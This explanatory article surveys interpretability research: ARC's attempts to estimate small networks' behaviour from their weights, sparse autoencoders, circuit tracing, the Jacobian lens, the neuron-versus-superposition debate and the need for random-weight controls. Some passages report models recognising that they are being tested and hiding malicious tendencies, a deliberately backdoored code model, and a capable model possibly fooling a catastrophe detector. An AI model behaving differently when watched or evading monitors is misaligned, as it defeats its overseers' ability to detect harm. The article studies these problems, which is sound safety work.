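There are six such regions, all wedges that meet at the origin. If x₀ is positive, only the first neuron is active after the first step, and if x₀ is negative, only the second is. Each of these two cases splits into three at the second step, after which either neuron may be active alone or both may be.

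In the four wedges away from the diagonal x₀ = x₁, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that Δ has the correct sign. For instance, if both numbers are positive, x₁ is the larger number and a₁ the larger coefficient, then Δ must be negative, which is correct. The other two wedges contain the diagonal, where the numbers are close together and the coefficients have to be almost equal. They agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

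A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts the network's dividing line away from the true diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these two wedges. The two slivers between the lines together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. ARC draws the inputs from a bell curve that favours no direction, so the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 cases, which matches its actual error rate. Measuring that rate by running the network would take tens of thousands of samples.

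ARC counts 40 bits of surprise in total. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each entry of A was larger or smaller than 1 in size, adds 14 bits. Finding which coefficient is larger in the four outer wedges adds 4 more. The two near-matches add 11 bits each, since a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ is as unlikely as 11 heads in a row. Making those coefficients nearly equal probably did take optimisation during training, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, and is "relatively comfortable" calling this full understanding.

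### From 32 weights to 432

| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | About 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

Checking one region at a time is practical only for very small networks. At every step each neuron is either active or not, so a network with d neurons that reads n numbers could have up to 2^(d × n) patterns of activity. The maximum is 16 for the ten-weight network, though only six patterns occur. It is 4,096 for the 32-weight network and about 10⁴⁸ for the 432-weight network. Geometry rules out most of these patterns, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with depth, and each number the network reads acts as another layer.

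An explanation of that kind would also fail ARC's test, even if someone had the patience to write it. At the usual 32 bits per weight, 432 weights take up about 14,000 bits, and the optimisation that selected them cannot exceed that. The explanation would record what the network does everywhere without explaining why, and checking tens of thousands of regions at a bit or more each would take more bits than listing the weights.

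In the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries, where parts of the network nearly mirror one another, to treat several cases as one. It produced two mechanistic estimates of the network's accuracy, which needed different amounts of computing depending on which symmetries they used. Each did roughly as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but says this is less clear than for the smaller one. It still learned enough to build a better version by hand, which is good evidence that it had found the right idea.

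For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job, and it found five. Suppose the sequence begins 3, 9, 4, 7.

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest one: 9.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that record: 0.
- Neuron 7 holds the overall record minus the latest number: 9 − 7 = 2.
- Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second-latest number, 4, out of the record: again 2.
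- Neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest number, 9. The record is then 7, and 7 − 7 = 0.

These are all approximate, and the records count zero as a number, so they never go negative. They are useful because leaving out a number lowers the record only if that number was the largest, and the record then drops to the second largest. The gap between neurons 7 and 1 shows that the 9 was the largest number and that the second largest is 2 below it.

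ARC extended this into a hand-built network that computes a "leave-one-out" record for all ten positions and gets 99% of sequences right. But it needs 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must do at least part of the job another way.

The explanation did not extend beyond neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, whose jobs are visible because they have only a few strong connections. Most of the other 11 are connected much more densely. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built network. It also had no account of the errors its approximations introduce, which grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC could therefore describe much of what the five neurons do, but could not deduce from the weights why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 90%.

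After this failure, ARC issued a public challenge to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than random sampling would have using the same amount of computing. To rule out lucky guesses, the method must also work on average over copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

Among the readers who took this up, Martin Keane found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%, so the smaller numbers seem to interfere. Disabling almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, so the 11 unexplained neurons are not redundant. The network also appears to encode its answer in two different ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. Keane described his own account as lengthy and partly hand-waving. These findings are good leads, but they come from watching the network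 run, and the challenge requires a deduction from its weights.

As of late September 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had announced no solution by a person or an AI. In May, its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described such estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

### Larger networks by looser standards

ARC mentions earlier attempts at full understanding, including work on networks trained to do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Neel Nanda and others found that small transformers trained on such sums learned to treat each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the angle for 2.

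The network has no protractor, but it can hold the sine and cosine of each angle and combine them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

The network then scores every candidate answer C by cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C points in the same direction as the sum. This was striking because nobody had put trigonometry into the network. The discovery identifies the algorithm that the network runs, but ARC also wants to calculate from the weights how accurately the network runs it.

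Researchers have automated some of this work. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for converting small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time like those in AlgZoo, into Python code. The method first turns a network into a finite state machine, a list of internal states with rules for moving between them. When the conversion works, a person can read a program instead of a table of weights. It worked on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, which were chosen because small networks can learn them. GPT-4 tried to write programs for the same tasks and succeeded on 30, but it failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved.

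People can understand much larger networks when other people designed them. Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle in which solvers received a complete network, including its weights, and had to find out what it computed. The network had about 2,500 linear layers and output 0 for almost any text, so running it on samples revealed almost nothing. The firm also built it so that solvers could not work backwards automatically from a non-zero output.

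A university student called Alex started with the last layers and saw that all the weights were whole numbers. That meant someone had designed the network by hand, probably for a specific calculation. The last two layers compared each of 16 bytes, v, with a fixed target value, x, by computing

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

This is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. For example, if v is x + 5, it gives 4 − 10 + 6 = 0. The final neuron added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it could output 1 only if all 16 bytes matched. Alex concluded that the rest of the network must be one big equation that turned the input text into those bytes, and traced it through the earlier layers. Jane Street had not been sure that anyone could solve the puzzle, but Alex eventually did.

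Alex learned more from a few minutes with the weights than millions of test runs would have revealed. If AI companies designed their models this way, inspecting them would be hard but feasible. Alex could assume that every part was there for a reason an engineer would understand, an assumption ARC could not make about AlgZoo's 432 weights.

### Beating random sampling

ARC now works less on full understanding than on a goal it considers easier, which is to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as sampling does. Averaging a network's outputs over N random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that there is always a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, provided it is given a suitable explanation of the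 network that is no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's size.

This alone leaves a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

ARC believes the principle because checking inputs at random should never beat choosing them deliberately. For example, a network with 100 true-or-false inputs might output 1 only 49% of the time when it should do so half the time. About 10,000 random samples would detect the difference. If the gap is too big to be luck, something must cause it. Perhaps only the first 10 inputs affect the output, and the network happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An estimator that uses this fact can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work.

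This argument works only if someone can always put the cause into a short explanation, which is most of what needs proving. ARC presents the principle as a conjecture and has not fully formalised it, because it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

Even if ARC succeeded, people might still not understand the network, because ARC expects the structures inside real networks to be far too complex. The explanation would be in a formal language and might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would take it as input and return a number. Someone judging safety would be trusting the algorithm, much as Shen's doctors trust an electrocardiogram machine, but could study the algorithm separately from the AI.

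The principle's main success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate the average output, over random inputs, of multilayer perceptrons with random weights. A multilayer perceptron is a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

A single neuron shows why calculating an average can be more efficient than sampling. If the neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output after the ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling takes some 340,000 runs to get within about 0.001.

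In a full network the neurons depend on one another, so the method summarizes each layer as a whole, using statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones measure how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher ones measure how far the pattern departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and uses the weights to calculate those of each layer in turn, up to the output, without running the network. In a wide random network each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so the pattern is close to a bell curve and a few orders of cumulants are enough.

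For networks of a fixed depth, the paper proves that the best version of its method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, once the network is wide enough and the required precision is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four.

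The results for rare events matter more for safety. The researchers changed the end of the network so that it fired only when a value passed a high threshold, then estimated how often it would fire. Their method used about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs and estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. A tester who saw no such event in 5,695 runs could only have concluded from the 3/n rule that the rate was probably below 1 in 1,900.

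A network with four hidden layers of this width has about 330,000 weights. ARC can therefore estimate the behaviour of a network with 330,000 random weights very well, but it can't do the same for one with 432 trained weights. The main obstacle is evidently training rather than size, because training makes particular combinations of neurons matter, and a summary based on bell curves leaves those combinations out.

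The method works less well on deep networks, even random ones. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. The algorithms also often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware. ARC has offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers, and encourages entrants to use language models. James Henry reports that sampling was still the best approach in the contest's first phase.

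### Estimating a catastrophe before it happens

ARC wants these methods so that it can measure how often an AI system would do something catastrophic before it has happened even once. Suppose a second system, a catastrophe detector, raises the alarm only when three conditions all hold, and each holds in one case in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold in one case in 10¹⁸. Nobody can run 10¹⁸ tests, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three rates separately, and multiplying them gives the rate at which all three conditions hold.

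Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If they have a common cause, they could all hold in one case in a million, which is a trillion times more often than the estimate. A model trying to cause harm would be such a cause. ARC accepts that its estimates, unlike proofs, may need revising when someone points out more structure. It backed research on compact proofs of a network's accuracy but thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between the parts. ARC instead assumes that the parts do not interact in any special way until somebody finds that they do, and hopes to search thoroughly enough to find the interactions that matter. If the search misses one, a safety judgement based on the estimate could be wrong.

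*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes ARC's plan to carry out the search while the network trains. A program records each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. A mechanistic estimator uses this record and a description of the inputs the model will receive to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Training then reduces that probability along with the ordinary loss.

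One reason to look for an explanation during training is that the finished weights might be impossible to understand. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. An inspector could not make sense of weights scrambled this way, but someone who had watched the training might know what had gone into them. ARC hopes that finding the explanation would take no longer than training itself, which would roughly double the total computation.

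Calculating the probability of a disaster would be very useful, because training could then reduce that probability from the start. Ordinary training cannot teach a model to avoid a disaster that never comes up in training. Wu and colleagues tried a harmless version, training a small network to imitate a random one using only calculated estimates. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

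Most of the plan has yet to be worked out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares it to a proof by induction. The result for random networks is part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. ARC has ideas for this step but no working method.

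ARC also has to deal with real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which follow no known formula. It now regards this as a series of bounded technical problems but has spent very little time on them. It also has not decided what the system should count as good or catastrophic, which the agenda's author considers the most neglected part of the agenda. A detector built from existing AI models could be a start, but a more capable model might learn to fool it. An optional tool would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, but the author writes that he cannot begin to explain how it would work.

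The most immediate gap is in turning structure into something an estimator can use. ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The author wants to see good toy examples on simple models of computation, and writes that continued failure to produce them "will be a huge red flag".

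## What can be read from the inside of a large model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could not fully explain a network of 432 weights, yet other researchers regularly publish findings about the insides of models with billions of weights. They can do this because they attempt less. They look for parts of a model that represent something a person can name, and for connections between those parts, but they don't try to calculate how often the model will fail. In October 2026, an argument began over whether they had been looking at the right parts.

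### What makes a neuron fire

A typical language model has two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a name to a later "she". MLP layers consist of neurons. Both kinds read from and add to the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has a residual stream 5,120 numbers long and about 1.6 million neurons.

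To find out what a neuron does, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where it was highest. If those passages are all about shipwrecks, a reasonable first guess is that the neuron responds to shipwrecks. The researchers then write new passages, some about shipwrecks and some about harbours, and check whether the guess predicts which ones activate the neuron. With an image model, they can also start from random pixels and use calculus to adjust them in small steps that most increase the neuron's activation.

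Often the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly had nothing obvious in common. The most famous case was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for years most neurons seemed to be like this. Cammarata, who worked on several of the early studies, recalls that in 2023 Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. He also recalls that a project he had started at OpenAI found that year that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

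If the same neuron fires for cake recipes and for plans to deceive the user, a safety inspector who sees it fire has little evidence that the model is planning to deceive.

### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work, if their activations can be negative as well as positive. Give each of three features its own pair of values:

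cats = (1, 0), cars = (−0.5, 0.87), dates = (−0.5, −0.87).

These point 120° apart when drawn as arrows. To measure how much "cat" is present, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching cat number and adds the results. If the input contains only a cat, the cat reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers all three features from two neurons without error.

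If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings are about 0.5 for cats, 0.5 for cars and −1 for dates, so both features are read at half strength. The scheme therefore works well as long as few features are active at once. That is plausible for language, since most passages are unrelated to most topics.

Neither neuron represents a single concept here. The first neuron's activation rises for cats and falls for both cars and dates, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic.

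Longer lists of numbers have much more room for features whose directions overlap slightly. A list of 5,120 numbers allows at most 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, but two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√5,120, or 1.4%. A network that can tolerate a little interference could therefore fit in far more than 5,120 features.

### Separating the features

If networks do this, researchers have to undo the overlap before they can study anything. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features at a time. It takes a list of activations, x, and computes

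f = ReLU(Wx + b), then x̂ = Df + c.

The list f is usually much longer than x. Each entry measures how strongly one candidate feature is present, and the matching column of D gives that feature's direction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers keep the columns of D at a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the second term just by shrinking f and scaling up D. In the two-neuron example, training minimises the loss by learning the cat, car and date directions, because one active feature is then enough for most inputs.

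The autoencoder learns features without labels. People, or other AI models, name each one afterwards by reading the passages on which it fires. Anthropic found its Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

It is hard to know how much a good score matters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by lowering the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Nanda and colleagues later wrote that they could not say how much error was acceptable, or what a lower error implied about a feature's usefulness. They learned more from testing the features on a practical task. They had expected detectors built from a few such features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary detectors, but this was largely false.

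They still rate sparse autoencoders highly for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a given person. Anthropic has kept using them too. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call them a valuable tool and describe a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Tracing a circuit

Researchers trace circuits to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features does not show. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers choose a behaviour, find which parts contribute to it, and change those parts to see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

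Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) assembled 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The cause turned out to lie in attention. To decide how much information should flow from an earlier position to the current one, an attention layer computes a list of numbers for each, called the key and the query, and multiplies them together. If the query is the sum of a refusal feature r and everything else, a, while the key is the sum of a harm feature h and everything else, c, the score is

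(a + r)·(c + h) = a·c + a·h + r·c + r·h.

Researchers can split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. In Haiku, the contribution from pairing a refusal feature in the query with harm features in the key was negative, so the model attended less to the correct answer when both were present. When Goel and colleagues turned down a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

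Accuracy of 48.1% on two-choice questions is close to guessing. A model that found the correct answer but never gave it would have scored near zero. The score fits the researchers' finding that the relevant attention heads fail to pick up the correct option, though a model that found every answer but gave only half of them would score about the same. The rise to 93% is good evidence that the refusal feature causes much of the low accuracy. Establishing this took a team of researchers, and it covers only one behavior of one model in one question format. Anthropic publishes such updates as preliminary results.

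### Words the model has not said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a much quicker way to inspect a model. The lens turns the activations at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, now or later.

After a model's last layer, a fixed table, W_U, converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the same table to earlier layers, but the results are often gibberish because the layers do not all encode things in the same way. The Jacobian lens translates an earlier layer's residual stream into the last layer's encoding before applying the table.

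To build the translation for layer ℓ, researchers measure how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at that layer changes each number in the final one, at the same position in the text and at every later position. They average these measurements over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. For an activation h, the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where "norm" rescales the list and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

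Averaging across prompts is essential because some effects are specific to one prompt. In a question about spiders' legs, a direction in the activations may push the model towards "eight" only because of how the question is worded. The same direction does nothing for "eight" in other prompts, so the effect mostly averages out. A direction that represents spiders makes the word "spider" a little more likely in stories, lists and quizzes, so its effect remains after averaging.

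In an example from *Jacobian Lens*, part of the Neuronpedia website for exploring models' internals, someone asks a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing any reasoning. The lens shows "spider" partway through the model's computation, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The lens is useful for safety because it reveals some of the reasoning that a model no longer writes down. When Anthropic's researchers tested how Claude models behave, they saw words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the readout, a sign that the model recognised it was being tested. When they removed those representations, previously hidden malicious tendencies sometimes appeared. In a model deliberately trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

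A clean readout would not prove that a model is harmless, though. The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it has no entry for most plans. Its output is noise in roughly the first third of the model. Most of the model's features also lie outside the part of the activations that the lens describes. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model could still speak fluently and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens therefore has a good chance of revealing harm that requires several steps of silent reasoning, but it might miss harm that the model can produce automatically.

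Some of the noise is fixable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a lens that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and mostly discards the clusters with poor readouts. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* calls the original an imperfect approximation that could, with some work, become a standard tool for auditors. According to a comment on the review, the lens finds the variables in a computation, such as "spider", but not the algorithm that produced them. This distinction applies to much of this research.

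### The case against superposition

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, thinks the field was wrong to give up on neurons. If he is right, researchers can study the network itself without using a second network to untangle it.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model that did most to persuade people that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If the original had mixed concepts for lack of room, the new version should have too, because it was no larger. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons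 for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata then went back to the original example of superposition, a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, supposedly so that later neurons could reassemble it. He reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

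He proposes that neurons in language models start detecting new, related things as they learn, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think its jobs were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the estimate depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditors ignore it, and on what they count as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

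The second caveat is more serious: with enough ingenuity, a person could find a connection between almost any two things that activate a neuron. Someone who knows the neuron's history would see its responses to "Iy" and "do it yourself" as a single function. A high score for tidiness therefore means little unless the descriptions can also be used to predict what the neuron will do next.

### Goodfire's tests and the replies

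Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported such tests a month later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are grouped into many separate blocks called experts and a router selects a few experts for each token.

To test how many neurons matter at any moment, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and which later parts of the model use its output, and grouped its firings by role. Most neurons had only one role, or one that far outweighed the others, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

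The last tests measured how well short descriptions of neurons predict their behavior. AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on the neurons. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages that excite the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair at best. The researchers could also use the descriptions to produce text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

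These results are much more than a list of labels, but they are less impressive for an inspector looking for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and its description is right 95% of the time about both passages where it does and passages where it doesn't. An inspector using the description on 1,000 passages would find the one real case and get about 50 false alarms. The loss figure is also an average, so a rise of 2.9% could mean that every prediction gets slightly worse, or that the loss on one token in 100 nearly quadruples while the rest stay the same.

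In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far the findings extend, applying the sparsity test to 23 open models and allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of conventional models. When inneratom-ai counted an always-on block of neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left alone, the share in Goodfire's own model was about 18% under Goodfire's rule.

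Another objection concerns the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was meant to predict behaviour in new situations, and would like to see the same tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. These tests seem to me the right priority for anyone judging safety, because a description learned from ordinary text is most likely to fail on such inputs.

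Two further studies suggest that both sides may be partly right. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the John of the New Testament Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, it seems to have two unrelated jobs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

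Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like superposition occurs in the residual stream. This is plausible because Qwen3-32B has about 320 neurons for every number in its residual stream, so the pressure to overlap is much greater there. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and researchers could still need sparse autoencoders, or something like them, to understand what passes between layers.

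### 90% and 0.01%

Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, and says that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. *Media Monitor* relays both opinions from *MIT Technology Review*. They date from October, before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Those measurements partly answer Potts's objection that the essay is a hunch, but his second objection is harder to answer.

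Hilton's figure doesn't conflict with the 90% figure, because the two measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function someone can name. ARC wants to deduce behaviour from weights, and naming a neuron's main function provides almost none of the information needed for that.

Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has about 15,000 weights, which take up about 245,000 bits at the usual 16 bits each. A 20-word description of a neuron holds perhaps 200 bits, less than 0.1% of that. This is a rough comparison, and Hilton reached his number a different way. It exaggerates the gap, because many of the stored bits probably do not matter. Even so, someone could label every neuron in the model correctly and record only a tiny fraction of what its weights specify.

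Understanding a model also requires knowing what its parts do together. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to predict one token nearly as well as usual. Even with a perfect ten-word label for each neuron, a reader would have almost three million words of explanation for a single token, and would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Small errors also build up. If a computation passes through ten neurons in turn and each label predicts correctly 95% of the time, all ten predictions are right only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. ARC ran into the same problem on a small scale in AlgZoo, where knowing what five neurons did was not enough to calculate the network's accuracy.

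Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Good labels would still help an inspector search a model for concepts related to deception, for example, and choose where to experiment, but they would not justify saying that the model will never deceive anyone.

### Two laboratories change their aims

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes the field's task as reverse engineering networks into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since turned away from that goal, for somewhat different reasons.

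Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. Besides superposition, they list several other obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first part did. Models also increasingly work through long chains of thought and calls to outside tools, so an explanation of how a model produces one token covers very little of what it does.

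Goodfire's findings would help with the first two of these. If neurons are already readable, researchers don't have to untangle them or accept the errors of a second network. Self-repair and long tasks remain as difficult as before. This may be why Nanda, according to *Media Monitor*, found Cammarata's work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

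The Google DeepMind team now measures its success on concrete tasks and starts each one with the simplest method that might work. It takes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of this approach. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts as a direction for evaluation awareness. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of investment. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that interpretability can have a large impact without near-complete understanding.

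Current models misbehave and write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly, and is studying what causes unwanted behaviour and how the effects of training carry over to new situations.

Not everyone accepts the change. In the discussion below the Google DeepMind post, one commenter said it looked as though everyone had given up, and argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity. Newton or Darwin, the commenter said, could not have known beforehand what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people in the field think such work can reduce the risk substantially. The two disagree mainly about how much understanding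 safety requires.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that if researchers have to beat simpler methods on a benchmark, the work that survives will be whatever beat the benchmark, whether or not anyone learned from it how the model works. Nanda and colleagues had anticipated a complaint like this, and argue that a task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it.

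Unlike that experiment, the audit of Sonnet 4.5 had no known right answer. Subtracting a direction from a model's activations can damage the model as well as make it less aware that it is being evaluated, and the damage itself may cause misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that such a change in behaviour comes from evaluation awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention.

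## How to check that an explanation of a model is true

The doubt about the Sonnet 4.5 audit applies to every explanation of a model. An explanation can be plausible and fit everything researchers have observed but still be wrong about the cause.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. A scan measures a very large number of spots, and if researchers test each one at the usual 5% threshold without allowing for the number of tests, about one in 20 will pass by chance.

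*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents a similar result for BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a model's activations. The probe could tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance. Anyone who didn't know the weights were random might have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

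The likely reason is that random layers scramble the input without erasing it. "Wonderful" and "awful" still produce different activations, and the probe itself learns to tell them apart. The paper lists similar findings for most of the field's methods. Sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

### Repeating the analysis on a random network

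The obvious remedy is to keep the architecture, randomise the weights, and run the whole analysis again. Researchers do this many times and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

If none of 20 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

When the researchers compared trained BERT with 100 random copies, the probe predicted sentiment much better than chance at every layer, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. BERT may still represent sentiment, but the probe's score isn't evidence that it does.

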